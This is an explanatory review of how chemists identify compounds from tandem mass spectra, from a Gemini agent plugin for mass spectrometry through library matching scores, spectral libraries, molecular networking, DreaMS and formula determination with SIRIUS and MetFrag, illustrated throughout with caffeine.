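# Mass Spec Skills and established software for identifying compounds from mass spectra

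## What a tandem mass spectrum shows, and what it means to identify a compound

Mass Spec Skills is a plugin that lets a Gemini language model run established chemistry software and search public databases to work out which molecule produced a mass spectrum. Google DeepMind released it on 25 November 2026 for Antigravity, an application in which a language model works as an agent, choosing and running tools in several steps. *Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity* (Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a pairing of "Gemini's chemical reasoning with established mass spectrometry tools". Chemists already had the tools, and what the pairing adds depends on what "identifying" a molecule means, because chemists use the word for several different operations.

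### From a sample to a spectrum

Mass spectrometry is a method of weighing molecules. Chemists use it to find out which compounds are in a drop of blood, a river or a plant extract. Under the right conditions, the instruments can detect attograms (10⁻¹⁸ g) of a substance, according to *Propagating annotations of molecular networks using in silico fragmentation*. Some analyses check only for compounds on a list, as an airport scanner does for explosives. Untargeted metabolomics aims to measure as many small molecules as possible without such a list, and a single sample can yield thousands of different ions whose identities are unknown beforehand.

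Measuring caffeine (C8H10N4O2) in coffee is a good example of a run. The coffee extract first passes through a liquid chromatograph, a column packed with fine particles. Compounds that cling to the particles come out later, so the mixture leaves the column spread over several minutes. The time when a compound comes out is its retention time.

The mass spectrometer steers molecules with electric fields, which act only on charged particles, so the molecules must first be charged. In electrospray ionization, the liquid leaving the column runs through a needle at high voltage and becomes a spray of charged droplets. As the droplets evaporate, a caffeine molecule typically gains a proton, which raises its mass from 194.0804 to 195.0877 daltons (one dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom). The instrument measures m/z, the mass of an ion divided by its charge, which numerically equals the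 mass for an ion with a single charge.

A first scan records every ion leaving the column at that moment. The instrument then lets through only ions in a narrow range of m/z, here around 195.09. It accelerates these intact ions, called precursor ions, into a chamber of gas, often helium or nitrogen, where collisions heat them until bonds break. A second scan records the masses and intensities of the charged pieces. This list of peaks is the tandem mass spectrum, or MS/MS spectrum.

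Protonated caffeine first loses methyl isocyanate (C2H3NO, mass 57.0215), leaving a fragment at m/z 138.0662. That fragment then loses carbon monoxide (CO, mass 27.9949), leaving another at m/z 110.0713. The lost pieces carry no charge and never reach the detector, so chemists infer them from the differences in m/z between peaks. Measured peaks differ slightly from the calculated values. *Isolation and Identification of Chemical Constituents from Zhideke Granules*, a study of a herbal medicine, lists caffeine peaks at m/z 195.0867, 138.0656 and 110.0711, which are about 5, 4 and 2 parts per million (ppm) too low.

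Peak heights are less stable than peak positions. A low-energy collision leaves much of the precursor intact, and a high-energy one breaks the fragments further, so the same compound gives different spectra at different collision energies. *General Intelligence-based Fragmentation (GIF)* (2025), a paper on simulating spectra, names this as one factor that confounds annotation, which means assigning a proposed structure or class to a signal.

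### What an exact mass settles and what it leaves open

Chemists state the error they will accept in parts per million (ppm) of the measured value. At m/z 195.0877, a tolerance of 5 ppm is 195.0877 × 5 / 1,000,000, or about 0.00098, so any peak from 195.0867 to 195.0887 counts as a match for protonated caffeine.

That is narrow enough to exclude many compounds. Ferulic acid, a common plant compound with the formula C10H10O4, has the same whole-number mass as caffeine, 194, but its protonated form appears at 195.0652, about 115 ppm away from caffeine's. Protonated C7H14O6, the formula of the sugar derivative methyl glucoside, appears at 195.0863. This is only 7 ppm from caffeine, so an analyst who works with a 10 ppm tolerance has to keep both formulas as candidates. Even at 5 ppm, the herbal medicine's peak at 195.0867 is ambiguous. It is 2 ppm from the sugar formula and 5 ppm from caffeine,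 so ranking by precursor mass alone puts the wrong formula first.

The fragments rule out C7H14O6. The first two measured peaks differ by 57.0211, and a loss of C2H3NO fits that gap to within 0.0004. C7H14O6 contains no nitrogen, and the nearest loss it could supply, C3H5O, is much too heavy at 57.0340. For a molecule as light as caffeine, an accurate precursor mass and one or two fragments can leave a single formula. For heavier molecules, the number of possible formulas within the same 5 ppm grows quickly, and chemists also need the isotope pattern, the small satellite peaks from molecules that contain a heavier form of carbon or another element.

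This arithmetic works only if we know how the molecule got its charge. Caffeine can pick up a sodium ion instead of a proton, and it then appears at 217.0696. Mistaking that peak for a protonated molecule gives an incorrect neutral mass of 216.0623, and so a search for the wrong compound. The form in which a molecule carries its charge is called its adduct. Besides sodium, El Abiead, Mohanty and colleagues (2025) list ammonium, potassium, calcium, chloride and formate in *A Perspective on Unintentional Fragments and Their Impact on the Dark Metabolome*. Two molecules may also share one charge, which for caffeine gives a peak at 389.1680. A molecule may also break apart before the instrument selects any ions, producing an in-source fragment that can be mistaken for a separate compound. For example, ornithine that has lost its amine group gives a spectrum much like that of proline, another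 amino acid. According to the same paper, a single compound can produce dozens of signals, and in extreme cases more than a hundred.

Even if the adduct is right and the formula is certain, the structure may still be almost entirely undetermined, because a formula only counts atoms. *JESTR*, a paper on ranking candidate molecules, gives the example of C12H18N2O2, a formula shared by 44,374 known structures in the public database PubChem. Molecules with the same formula, called isomers, have the same exact mass, so measuring it more accurately does not help to tell them apart.

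Sometimes the fragments also do little to distinguish isomers. The body breaks caffeine down by removing one of its three methyl groups. Depending on which group is removed, the product is theophylline, theobromine or paraxanthine, all with the formula C7H8N4O2. According to *Protomer Formation Can Aid the Structural Identification of Caffeine Metabolites*, theophylline and paraxanthine both follow caffeine's fragmentation pathway and lose methyl isocyanate. In *Distinguishing Isomeric Caffeine Metabolites through Protomers and Tautomers*, Geue, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) told the isomers apart easily, but they used infrared spectroscopy of the ions, which requires equipment that a metabolomics laboratory does not normally have.

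### Four claims behind the word "identified"

A chemist who reports a compound as identified may be making any of four claims, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The most modest identification is a molecular formula. A spectrum can also identify a compound's class without determining its complete structure. Bittremieux, Wang and Dorrestein, in *The critical role that spectral libraries play*, show a spectrum with several fragments typical of acylcarnitines, molecules involved in fat metabolism. It matches hexenoylcarnitine, but it would also match 14 isomers that differ in the position and orientation of a double bond. The spectrum therefore identifies the class but not the exact molecule. The class may be enough for a biologist who wants to know whether fat metabolism has changed.

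A candidate structure is a claim about how all the atoms connect, on the evidence of the spectrum. It may rest on a strong match to a measured spectrum of the same compound or only on a computer's judgement that the fragments look plausible. A confirmed identity requires something that no software can supply: a pure sample of the suspected compound, the reference standard, measured under the same conditions. *Authenticity Assessment of Five Monofloral Honeys Based on Phytochemical Profiles* makes this kind of claim for caffeine in citrus honey, where retention time, ultraviolet absorption and MS/MS spectrum all agreed with a commercial standard. (The paper writes the loss of 57 as C2H2NO, one hydrogen short, a slip that the subtraction above exposes at once.)

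To distinguish these claims, most environmental chemists and many in metabolomics use a five-level scale that Emma Schymanski and colleagues published in 2014. The table gives the levels as three recent works apply them: the review *Identification of Emerging Organic Pollutants in Aquatic Environments Under the Omics-Based Framework* and the laboratory studies *Comprehensive HRMS Chemical Characterization of Pomegranate-Based Antioxidant Drinks* and *Transformation-Aware Molecular Networking for Interpretation of Untargeted LC–HRMS Data*.

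| Level | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | An exact mass of interest | A measured m/z and nothing more |
| 4 | A molecular formula | Data that leave only one formula |
| 3 | One or more tentative structures | Fragments that fit, often by computer prediction, while other structures, such as positional isomers, remain possible |
| 2b | A probable structure | Diagnostic fragments or chemical context that favour one structure, without a library spectrum |
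| 2a | A probable structure | A clear match to a measured spectrum in a library |
| 1 | A confirmed structure | A reference standard with the same m/z, MS/MS spectrum and retention time |

Level 1 is often out of reach because nobody sells the standard. *Identifying Food Packaging Migrants*, a review of the chemicals that seep from packaging into food, notes that level 2 is frequently the best chemists can do for substances that form unintentionally in the material. Bittremieux and his co-authors describe two ways to get from a family-level match to a confirmed molecule. Chemists can use another method, such as nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals how atoms connect, or they can run every possible isomer through the same instrument and check that one of them leaves the column at the same time as the unknown.

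The Metabolomics Standards Initiative published a competing scale with four levels in 2007, as *Stable Isotope–Assisted Plant Metabolomics* recounts. Its level 2 is a match to a spectral library, level 3 is a compound class and level 4 is an unknown, so "level 3" means a class on this scale and a tentative structure on the Schymanski scale. In 2017 a working group of the Metabolomics Society added a level 0 to the Initiative's scale for an isolated pure compound with its full three-dimensional structure. In 2025 *Updated Guidance for Communicating PFAS Identification Confidence with Ion Mobility Spectrometry* adapted the Schymanski scale to PFAS, the persistent fluorinated chemicals, with a checklist of minimum requirements at each level. It also covers collision cross section, a measure of an ion's size and shape.

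Laboratories differ even in how they apply the same scale. The pomegranate study accepts a library match at level 2a if its similarity is above 0.7 out of 1, whereas *Untargeted plasma metabolomics and risk of colorectal cancer* requires more than 0.9 for level 2. *Integrated Chemical and Toxicity Screening of Tap Drinking Water across Western Oregon* merges 2a with 2b and assigns level 3 to any library match whose retention time disagrees with the prediction or cannot be checked. A level number is therefore informative only alongside the paper's own definition. An accuracy figure for software likewise needs a definition of "correct", which may mean the right formula, the right connections between atoms or the right molecule in three dimensions.

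### Reference spectrum, database entry or neither

How much a chemist can learn about an unknown compound depends heavily on what others have already recorded about it. Caffeine is easy to identify because many laboratories have measured pure caffeine and deposited the result in a spectral library, a collection of spectra from known compounds. Software only has to compare the unknown's spectrum with the one in the library.

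Many other compounds have a published structure in a database such as PubChem but no measured spectrum in any library the chemist can search. In *Multilaboratory Untargeted Mass Spectrometry Metabolomics Collaboration to Identify Bottlenecks* (2025), several teams annotated the same data from the medicinal plant *Withania somnifera*. The online libraries had no spectra for many of the plant's known constituents, automatic matching performed poorly, and the teams had to add information from published papers by hand. Software can help with such compounds only if it can judge how well a structure fits a spectrum without a reference spectrum for comparison.

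The remaining compounds are in neither kind of collection, so the chemist has to work out a structure from the evidence. Chemists are still discovering such compounds. El Abiead and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1,600 new natural products a year between 1995 and 2015, with no sign of a slowdown.

An analyst cannot tell from the spectrum alone which of these cases applies. A failed library search may mean that the compound is new, or that the library holds its protonated form while the sample contained the sodium adduct. The share of unexplained signals that falls into each case is also disputed, and it matters a great deal for a tool that searches databases. *谷歌推出 Mass Spec Skills 质谱识别工具* (杨, 2026), a report on Google DeepMind's announcement for the Chinese news site DoNews, relays the claim that a large share of the molecules behind unannotated signals are already in public databases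 and lack only a spectrum.

Isotope-labelling experiments suggest that the share without any entry is large too. Researchers feed cells a heavy isotope, which labels the molecules the cells make, so contaminants can be excluded. El Abiead and colleagues report that in 293T, one of the most thoroughly studied human cell lines, 732 of 871 labelled molecules could not be matched to known compounds. The proportion of catalogued molecules may well be higher in a blood sample than in cultured cells, because blood also contains compounds from food, drugs and their products.

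### How much of a dataset chemists can annotate

According to 杨, Google DeepMind says that databases of spectra cover about 5% of measured spectra on average and 10% in human samples. *Open access repository-scale propagated nearest neighbor suspect spectral library for untargeted metabolomics* (Bittremieux, Avalon and colleagues, 2023) gives the same numbers and cites an earlier publication for them, so the estimate was already some years old at the release. Tomáš Pluskal, a chemist at IOCB Prague quoted by LabRulez, puts the share below 10% even with the best machine learning methods. *Metabolic Comparison and Molecular Networking of Antimicrobials in Streptomyces Species* cites 1.8% to 2%.

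Part of the spread arises because the figures come from different years. GNPS, a public platform for mass spectrometry data, regularly searches all its datasets again with the newest libraries. Bittremieux and colleagues reported in a 2022 review that the average share of annotated spectra there rose six- or sevenfold, from 2% in 2014 to 13% in 2022, while the platform's own libraries grew about twenty-five-fold, from 23,790 spectra to 586,647.

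The share of signals that can be annotated also depends on the rules for accepting a match. *Functional metabolomics of the human scalp* annotated 2% to 4% of the signals in each of its datasets when it accepted only matches to the library compound itself. The share rose to between 9% and 10% when the search also accepted analogs, which differ from the library compound by some chemical modification. These extra annotations are weaker claims because they suggest a compound's chemical family rather than its exact identity.

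Percentages also depend on whether one counts spectra, features (signals with a particular m/z and retention time) or molecules, because one molecule can produce many features and spectra. In 2024 Martin Giera and colleagues argued that much of what looks unknown could be extra signals of this kind. They had measured about 931,000 reference compounds with the collision energy nominally at zero, and could attribute about 70% of the ions to in-source fragments. If that held for real samples, metabolomics would have considerably less "dark matter", a 2015 paper's name for the unidentified signals.

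It probably does not hold. El Abiead and colleagues object that pure standards at high concentration fragment far more than compounds in a biological extract, where most published estimates put fragments below 10% of peaks. *Systematic pre-annotation explains the "dark matter" in LC-MS metabolomics* (Chi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) also reports that they made up less than 10% of features across 61 public datasets. It does report far fewer compounds than features, so many features are duplicates, but most of the compounds were still unidentified. Counting molecules instead of features raises the annotated share but still leaves most of them unannotated. In a carefully cleaned reference dataset from the US standards agency NIST, more than 82% of the molecules had no structural annotation.

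Common compounds are also annotated more often than rare ones. El Abiead and colleagues write that a signal found in more than half of all blood samples has roughly a 50% chance of being annotated, while the chance for infrequent or faint signals is often well below 5%. A study that discards rare signals before calculating its annotation rate will therefore report a higher rate than one that keeps them. The choice of denominator can also raise the rate. Each team in the *Withania* collaboration reported about 40% of the analytes in a consensus table, but the table contained only compounds that the teams had annotated between them, so unexplained signals were not counted.

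Finally, a figure given as a share of spectra excludes ions that the instrument never selected for fragmentation. *Evaluation of MassFrontier, MetFrag, MS-FINDER, and SIRIUS for Metabolite Annotation* cites MS/MS coverage of only about 30% to 60% in untargeted experiments. The other signals have an m/z and a retention time but no fragments, so software that interprets MS/MS spectra can't be used on them until someone runs the sample again to fragment them.

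## Matching a spectrum to a library of measured spectra

In library matching, software compares an unknown compound's spectrum with spectra measured from known compounds, and ranks the known compounds by how similar their spectra are. *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools* (Asher, Stienstra and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard method for working out a structure. A clear match places the identification at level 2a on the Schymanski scale.

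### From two lists of peaks to one score

The caffeine spectrum from the coffee extract has peaks near m/z 195, 138 and 110. The software first cleans the spectrum by deleting the weakest peaks, which are often noise, and rescaling the rest so that the tallest has an intensity of 100. *Comprehensive Curation and Harmonization of Small-Molecule MS/MS Libraries in Spectraverse* (Gupta, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-off at 0.1% of the tallest peak.

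Next, the software discards every library entry whose precursor m/z is too far from the unknown's. A tolerance of 10 ppm excludes ferulic acid but keeps methyl glucoside, which is 7 ppm away. The software then pairs the unknown's fragment peaks with the reference's, using each peak at most once. With a tolerance of 0.02, a peak at 138.0656 in the unknown matches one at 138.0662 in the reference.

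The most common score is cosine similarity. It treats each spectrum as an arrow whose coordinates are the peak intensities, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the intensity of peak i in the unknown spectrum and bᵢ is its intensity in the reference. A peak found in only one spectrum is given an intensity of zero in the other. The score is 1 if the peaks have the same relative intensities in both spectra and 0 if the spectra share no peaks.

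Suppose the unknown has intensities of 60, 100 and 40 at m/z 195, 138 and 110, and the library's caffeine spectrum has 90, 100 and 20 (all intensities are invented). The numerator is 60 × 90 + 100 × 100 + 40 × 20 = 16,200. The two square roots are √15,200 ≈ 123.3 and √18,500 ≈ 136.0, and their product is about 16,769. The cosine is 16,200 / 16,769, or about 0.97. The library's peak at m/z 110 is only half as tall as the unknown's, but this hardly lowers the score because the taller peaks contribute most of the sum.

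Many programs reduce this dominance by taking the square root of each intensity first, which raises the caffeine score to 0.98. *Applying Tandem Mass Spectral Libraries for Solving the Critical Assessment* describes a version of NIST's search program that did this. Some programs also multiply by m/z because, as *Rapid Prediction of Electron−Ionization Mass Spectrometry Using Neural Networks* explains, heavier fragments are more characteristic of a molecule.

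Finally, the software ranks the entries and reports those above a threshold. *When the cure turns toxic*, a case report on poisonous plant alkaloids, gives one set of rules: a tolerance of 0.02 for precursors and fragments, a cosine of at least 0.6, and at least six matched fragments. The chemists also inspected every candidate match by eye. The caffeine pair above scored 0.97 but would fail these rules because it has too few matched fragments.

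The minimum number of matched peaks a search requires matters a great deal. Keys and Gentry (2026) tested this with 40 metabolites in *Evaluating the Effects of Acquisition and Search Parameters on Repository-Scale MS/MS Matching*. They made decoys, which are artificial spectra assembled from plausible fragments, and searched for both the decoys and the real spectra with MASST, a tool that looks for a spectrum in public datasets. They then divided the number of decoys that found a match by the number of real spectra that did. With a minimum of six matched peaks, this ratio stayed below 1% at every cosine threshold from 0.7 upwards. With four, it fell below 1% only at a threshold of about 0.9, and with two it stayed above 5% until the threshold passed 0.9.

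With so few compounds, 1% is only a few spectra. The decoys also do not imitate isomers, so the ratio leaves out the most common kind of confusion between real molecules. A strict rule also misses compounds that break into few fragments. One short acylcarnitine matched no public file when Keys and Gentry required six peaks and a cosine of 0.7, but matched 25,994 files when they required four peaks and a cosine of 0.8.

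### What modified cosine and spectral entropy correct

Plain cosine does not account for a shared skeleton when two molecules differ by a small group. Theophylline is caffeine without one methyl group, which makes it lighter by CH2, or 14.0157. Its protonated form appears at m/z 181.0720. It loses methyl isocyanate and then carbon monoxide, giving fragments at m/z 124.0505 and 96.0556. Each peak lies 14.0157 below its counterpart in caffeine, so no peaks coincide and the cosine is zero.

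Modified cosine can match two peaks if their m/z values are the same or differ by the m/z difference between the precursors. When theophylline is compared with caffeine, all three peaks then match, and theophylline can score as high as a second caffeine spectrum would. The method allows only one shift, so if two molecules differ at two separate places, a fragment that contains only one of those places shifts by a different amount and stays unmatched.

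Spectral entropy similarity corrects a different weakness, the influence of a single tall peak. The entropy of a spectrum is S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is a peak's share of the total intensity. It is zero for a spectrum with one peak and rises as the intensity spreads over more of them. Li, Kind and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral entropy outperforms MS/MS dot product similarity for small-molecule compound identification*, mix the two spectra in equal parts and compare the entropy of the mixture, S_AB, with the entropies of the originals, S_A and S_B:

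similarity = 1 − (2S_AB − S_A − S_B) / ln 4

Mixing two identical spectra leaves the entropy unchanged, so their similarity is 1. If two spectra share no peaks, mixing them increases the entropy by the maximum possible amount, and their similarity is 0. For spectra with an entropy S below 3, the method first raises each intensity to the power 0.25 + 0.25S, which gives small peaks more weight.

The caffeine pair scores 0.98 without this weighting and 0.99 with it, so the choice of score makes little difference there. The scores differ more when one fragment dominates. If two different molecules share a fragment of intensity 100, and each has three other peaks of intensity 20 that the other lacks, their cosine is 10,000 / 11,200, or 0.89, which most thresholds would accept. Their entropy similarity is 0.63 without the weighting and 0.43 with it. Li and colleagues give the real example of guanosine,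 a fairly complex molecule that yields only one abundant fragment.

Li and colleagues searched 434,287 spectra against the 2020 NIST library and found that entropy similarity outperformed 42 other scores, including cosine. *Defining the limits of plant chemical space* reports that a threshold of 0.75 kept false discoveries below 10% in their work. Cosine is still the most used score, and the review *Good practices and recommendations for using and benchmarking computational metabolomics metabolite annotation* warns that no default threshold suits every experiment.

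### The libraries and the programs that search them

NIST released its current tandem library in 2026, with 33% more compounds than the 2023 edition. In 2012 the library held 7,020 compounds, about a tenth of today's number. MassBank began in Japan in 2006 and is open to everyone. Neumann, Meier and colleagues (2025) describe its contents in *MassBank* and give a figure for METLIN, a commercial library with far more compounds than the others.

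| Library | Contents | Access |
|---|---|---|
| NIST tandem library | 3.2 million spectra of 68,635 compounds (2026) | Sold by distributors only |
| METLIN | Spectra of more than 931,000 compounds | Commercial |
| MassBank | 119,845 spectra of 18,529 compounds (May 2025), with over 10,000 spectra added in October 2025 | Open |
| GNPS libraries | Community-contributed spectra and copies of outside libraries such as MassBank | Open |
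| MoNA | Measured, computed and user-contributed spectra | Open |

MoNA stands for MassBank of North America, but a separate group at the University of California, Davis runs it. Its front page has shown a total of 0 records, so the site can't be relied on for the library's size. Bushuiev, Bushuiev and colleagues (2025) used 28,876 MoNA spectra of 6,355 molecules in *Self-supervised learning of molecular representations from millions of tandem mass spectra*.

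The table's figures should not be added together, because the open libraries contain copies of one another's spectra. For example, MassBank's spectra are also in GNPS and MoNA. Gupta and colleagues collected all the public reference spectra they could find, 1,672,217 in total, including some from the supplements of individual papers. After cleaning, 488,630 spectra of 44,237 molecules remained, which make up the Spectraverse library. The cleaning removed near-duplicates, spectra whose peaks all had the same height, and entries whose stated structure did not fit the precursor mass. Such errors are more likely in collections that accept contributions freely. *Curation of Mass Spectrometry Reference Data for Improved Identification and Dereplication* notes that the community-contributed part of GNPS is less curated than the rest.

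Commercial libraries are generally better curated, but according to Gupta and colleagues, users often cannot export the spectra from the vendor's software, and nobody may redistribute them. A model trained on such a library is therefore hard for others to reproduce.

The choice of program depends mostly on how much of the analysis a laboratory wants to automate. MS-DIAL and mzmine process whole runs by finding the signals in the raw data, grouping them and then searching a library. GNPS offers library search as a web service, and NIST supplies its own search program with its library. Programmers can use matchms, a Python package that cleans spectra and calculates the cosine, modified cosine and entropy scores, among others. It already has a skill, a set of instructions for AI agents on how to use it. The skill, K-Dense AI's *Matchms* (2026), covers the version of the package released in June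 2026.

### When the right compound scores low, or the wrong one high

Two spectra of the same compound can match poorly on these scores if they were measured at different collision energies. Suppose caffeine's three peaks have intensities of 100, 10 and 0 after a low-energy collision, and 5, 60 and 100 after a high-energy one (again invented numbers). The cosine between these two spectra is 0.09.

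Keys and Gentry measured the effect by recording each of their 40 compounds at seven settings, from 10% to 70% of the instrument's normalized energy scale. For every compound, the cosine between the 10% and 70% spectra was below 0.7, the default threshold in GNPS. Most compounds went from intact to fully fragmented within a range of only 20 percentage points. Spectra recorded at 40% or above generally resembled one another, and for most compounds, searching with the 40% spectrum alone found at least three-quarters of the matching public files. There were sharp exceptions even near that setting, such as a bile acid derivative for which the share of matches found fell from 93% with the 40% spectrum to under 2% with the 60% spectrum.

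Libraries deal with this by storing many spectra of each compound. MassBank encourages contributors to submit spectra measured at several collision energies, and NIST's library averages about 47 spectra per compound, including those from different instruments and precursor ions.

Adducts cause a more basic failure. If the caffeine in the sample carries sodium, the mass filter excludes the library's spectrum of protonated caffeine before the software compares any fragments. Removing the filter would not help much, because sodium adducts often fragment differently from protonated molecules or hardly fragment at all. The library needs a spectrum of the adduct itself. NIST lists 60,178 protonated and 26,100 deprotonated precursors, along with tens of thousands of ions that have lost water or ammonia or formed in the source in some other way. Spectraverse keeps the nine most common adducts. Gupta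 and colleagues warn that software without this range may mistake an ordinary compound in an unusual form for an unknown compound.

Noise matters most when the sample contains little of the compound. *Denoising Search doubles the number of metabolite and exposome annotations* tested a cleaning method on 240 standards, using the spectra from the largest amount as the reference. The method deletes fragments that recur with exactly the same intensity, which is typical of electronic noise, and fragments whose mass fits no part of the precursor's formula. Searching with this method doubled the number of annotations in human plasma. Gupta and colleagues applied only the electronic noise step to reference spectra and found that it made cosine slightly worse at telling compounds apart. The results probably differ because library spectra of pure standards have little noise to remove, so the cleaning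 mostly deletes real peaks.

Isomers are harder, because the precursor filter cannot separate them. For example, theophylline and paraxanthine both lose methyl isocyanate. Suppose both give peaks at m/z 181, 124 and 96, with intensities of 90, 100 and 20 in the library spectrum of theophylline and 50, 100 and 60 in that of paraxanthine. An unknown with intensities of 60, 100 and 40 scores 0.97 against theophylline and 0.98 against paraxanthine. If the unknown is theophylline, measured at a slightly higher energy than the reference, the wrong isomer ranks first. Raising the threshold does not help, since both candidates pass it, and the analyst needs a retention time or another kind of measurement. Asher and colleagues write that stereoisomers, which differ only in how their atoms are arranged in space, cannot be distinguished by MS/MS alone. Spectraverse therefore removes stereochemical information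 from its structures.

### Molecular networking

If no reference matches, the unknown may still resemble something in the library. Molecular networking, which GNPS made popular, calculates the modified cosine between all pairs of spectra in a dataset and links pairs that score above a threshold, so related molecules form clusters. If one member of a cluster has a library match, the chemist can interpret its neighbours from the differences in mass. A neighbour that is 15.9949 Da heavier probably has an extra oxygen atom, and one that is 14.0157 Da lighter probably has one fewer CH2 group.

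These inferences are weaker than a direct match. A neighbour of caffeine that lacks a CH2 could be theophylline, theobromine or paraxanthine, and the link does not show which methyl group is missing. The error can also grow along a chain of links, since each step adds another guess. NIST's program has a related function, the hybrid search, for compounds that are not in the library.

Bittremieux and colleagues built a library from such links. If an unidentified spectrum is close to an identified one, they add it as a "suspect", labelled with its neighbour's name and the difference in mass. They tested the library on 592 million spectra from 1,407 public datasets. The search required six matched peaks and a cosine of 0.8 but allowed precursors to differ by 2.0 m/z, which is about 10,000 ppm at caffeine's mass. Such a wide window admits data from older, less accurate instruments, but also many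 compounds that an exact-mass search would exclude.

### DreaMS, a similarity learned from unlabelled spectra

All the scores so far use formulas written by people, but DreaMS, a neural network from Bushuiev and colleagues at the Czech Academy of Sciences, learns its measure of similarity from data. It has 116 million parameters and is a transformer, the type of network used in large language models.

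The training needed no identified compounds. The researchers hid 30% of the peaks in a spectrum, choosing tall ones more often, and trained the network to predict their m/z. They also gave it two spectra from the same run and trained it to predict which compound left the column first. To do well at these tasks, the network has to learn regularities in how molecules break and how they behave in the column.

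The researchers extracted about 700 million spectra from public GNPS data. Training on all of them produced nothing useful, Roman Bushuiev and Tomáš Pluskal told The Analytical Scientist (*Living the DreaMS*, 2025). They suspected that noise and repetition were the cause, and training worked once they cut the collection to about 24 million good, varied spectra.

The trained network converts any spectrum into a list of 1,024 numbers, and the cosine between two lists is their similarity score. Even before further training, this score followed the structural similarity of molecules more closely than MS2DeepScore, a network trained on identified spectra for that purpose. But it often missed small differences between structures, which is a serious fault in a library search. The researchers therefore trained the network further on sets of three spectra, two from the same molecule and one from a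 different molecule whose mass was within 0.05 daltons of the first. This training moved the lists for the first two spectra closer together and the list for the third away from them.

After this step, Bushuiev and colleagues tested DreaMS on picking the right molecule from candidates within 10 ppm of the same mass, and it substantially outperformed 44 standard similarity scores. In selected examples, it also grouped spectra by molecule across different adducts and collision energies, which plain cosine fails to do. One graphics processor handles a million spectra in about an hour, so DreaMS is fast enough for whole repositories.

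With further training, the same network can predict more specific properties, such as whether a molecule contains fluorine. On 17,000 new spectra, 91% of its positive predictions were correct, and it identified 57% of the fluorinated molecules. SIRIUS, an established program for interpreting spectra, never exceeded 51% correct on the same test.

Bushuiev and colleagues also used DreaMS to connect 201 million public spectra in a network they call the DreaMS Atlas. One link joins a spectrum from a study of psoriasis to azoxystrobin, a fungicide. Such a link is a reason to buy the standard and check, but it does not show that the fungicide was in the sample, much less that it is related to the disease. The researchers trained DreaMS only on singly charged positive ions, and it does not use the isotope pattern. However good the similarity score, a library search can identify a compound only if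 the library contains it.

### How much of known chemistry the libraries cover

Asher and colleagues estimate that a typical spectral library contains 10,000 to 100,000 structures, compared with about 100 million compounds in PubChem. NIST's 68,635 compounds equal about 0.07% of PubChem's total. METLIN is well above the typical range, with 931,000 compounds, but that is still less than 1% of PubChem's total.

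These fractions understate how useful the libraries are in practice. PubChem lists many synthetic compounds that will never turn up in a blood sample, and NIST gives priority to the compounds that analysts are most likely to meet, such as drugs, pesticides and human metabolites. But the gap is slow to close, because each new entry normally requires a physical sample. For *MSnLib*, an open library, researchers measured seven collections of compounds and obtained usable spectra for 30,008 compounds, or 87%. More than 3,400 of these gave a spectrum only as negative ions, so a laboratory that measures only positive ions would have missed them.

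Libraries also favour compounds that are well studied and commercially available, as Gupta and colleagues point out. Drug metabolites and environmental breakdown products are often neither. The DreaMS Atlas gives some indication of how far public data extends beyond the libraries. A random spectrum in it is typically six links from the nearest library spectrum, so the libraries are spread fairly evenly across the network. But the weakest link on that path has a median similarity of 0.65. With an equal number of randomly chosen spectra in place of the library spectra, the median is 0.74. Bushuiev and colleagues conclude that many of the public spectra come from molecules unlike those in the libraries. Some of the difference may instead reflect how laboratories record pure standards.

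If the library lacks the right compound but contains an isomer with similar fragments, the search ranks the isomer first, possibly with a cosine score above 0.9. The score measures only how similar two spectra are, so it does not account for structures in PubChem that have the same formula but no spectrum to compare.

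## Searching databases of known structures by predicted fragments

Most structures in PubChem have no published spectrum, but software can still search them. It selects the structures whose mass fits the precursor ion, predicts the fragments each would produce, and ranks them by how well those fragments match the measured spectrum. The result of this method, called database retrieval, is normally a level 3 identification on the Schymanski scale until a reference standard confirms it.

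### Finding the formula first

Many programs start with the molecular formula, because knowing it rules out most candidates. The software tries every combination of atoms whose total mass matches the measured mass within the tolerance, and drops those that break the rules of chemical bonding. With only carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen allowed, two formulas remain for caffeine's mass at 10 ppm, its own and that of the sugar derivative methyl glucoside. At m/z 600, with sulfur, phosphorus and halogens also allowed, there may be hundreds of formulas.

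The isotope pattern narrows the choice of formula. About 1.1% of carbon atoms and 0.4% of nitrogen atoms are one mass unit heavier than usual. A molecule with caffeine's formula therefore has a satellite peak one unit above the main peak and about 10.3% as tall, compared with 8.0% for the sugar formula. Distinguishing the two formulas requires measuring the satellite peak's height to within about a tenth of its value.

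The fragments provide a further test of each candidate formula. The program SIRIUS, from Sebastian Böcker's group in Jena, runs this test by building fragmentation trees. For each candidate, it lists the smaller formulas that could account for each peak, then searches for the highest-scoring tree that joins them to the precursor at the root. Each branch represents a lost piece. A branch scores well if it explains a tall peak with a small mass error through a common loss, such as water or carbon monoxide, and badly if the loss is rare.

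Caffeine's formula gives a tree with two branches, for the successive losses of C2H3NO and CO. The sugar formula's tree has only a root, because no subset of its atoms weighs 138.0662 or 110.0713 within the tolerance. SIRIUS adds the tree score to the isotope score and ranks the formulas by the total.

If the molecule hardly fragments, the method has few peaks to match. Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026), in *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, also name halogenated molecules and masses above 600 daltons as difficult. Every extra element multiplies the number of possible formulas, and fluorine and iodine have only one natural isotope each, so they add no peaks to the isotope pattern. A search restricted to the wrong formula cannot return the right structure, so Ruttkies, Schymanski and colleagues (2016), in *MetFrag relaunched*, recommend searching by exact mass when more than one formula is possible.

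### MetFrag: breaking bonds and counting explained peaks

Even with the right formula, the software may have thousands of isomers to rank. The oldest general approach is to simulate breaking each candidate into fragments and check which measured peaks those fragments could produce. In *In silico fragmentation for computer assisted identification of metabolite mass spectra*, Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues (2010) introduced MetFrag, which does this for candidates from PubChem or from KEGG, a much smaller database of biological compounds.

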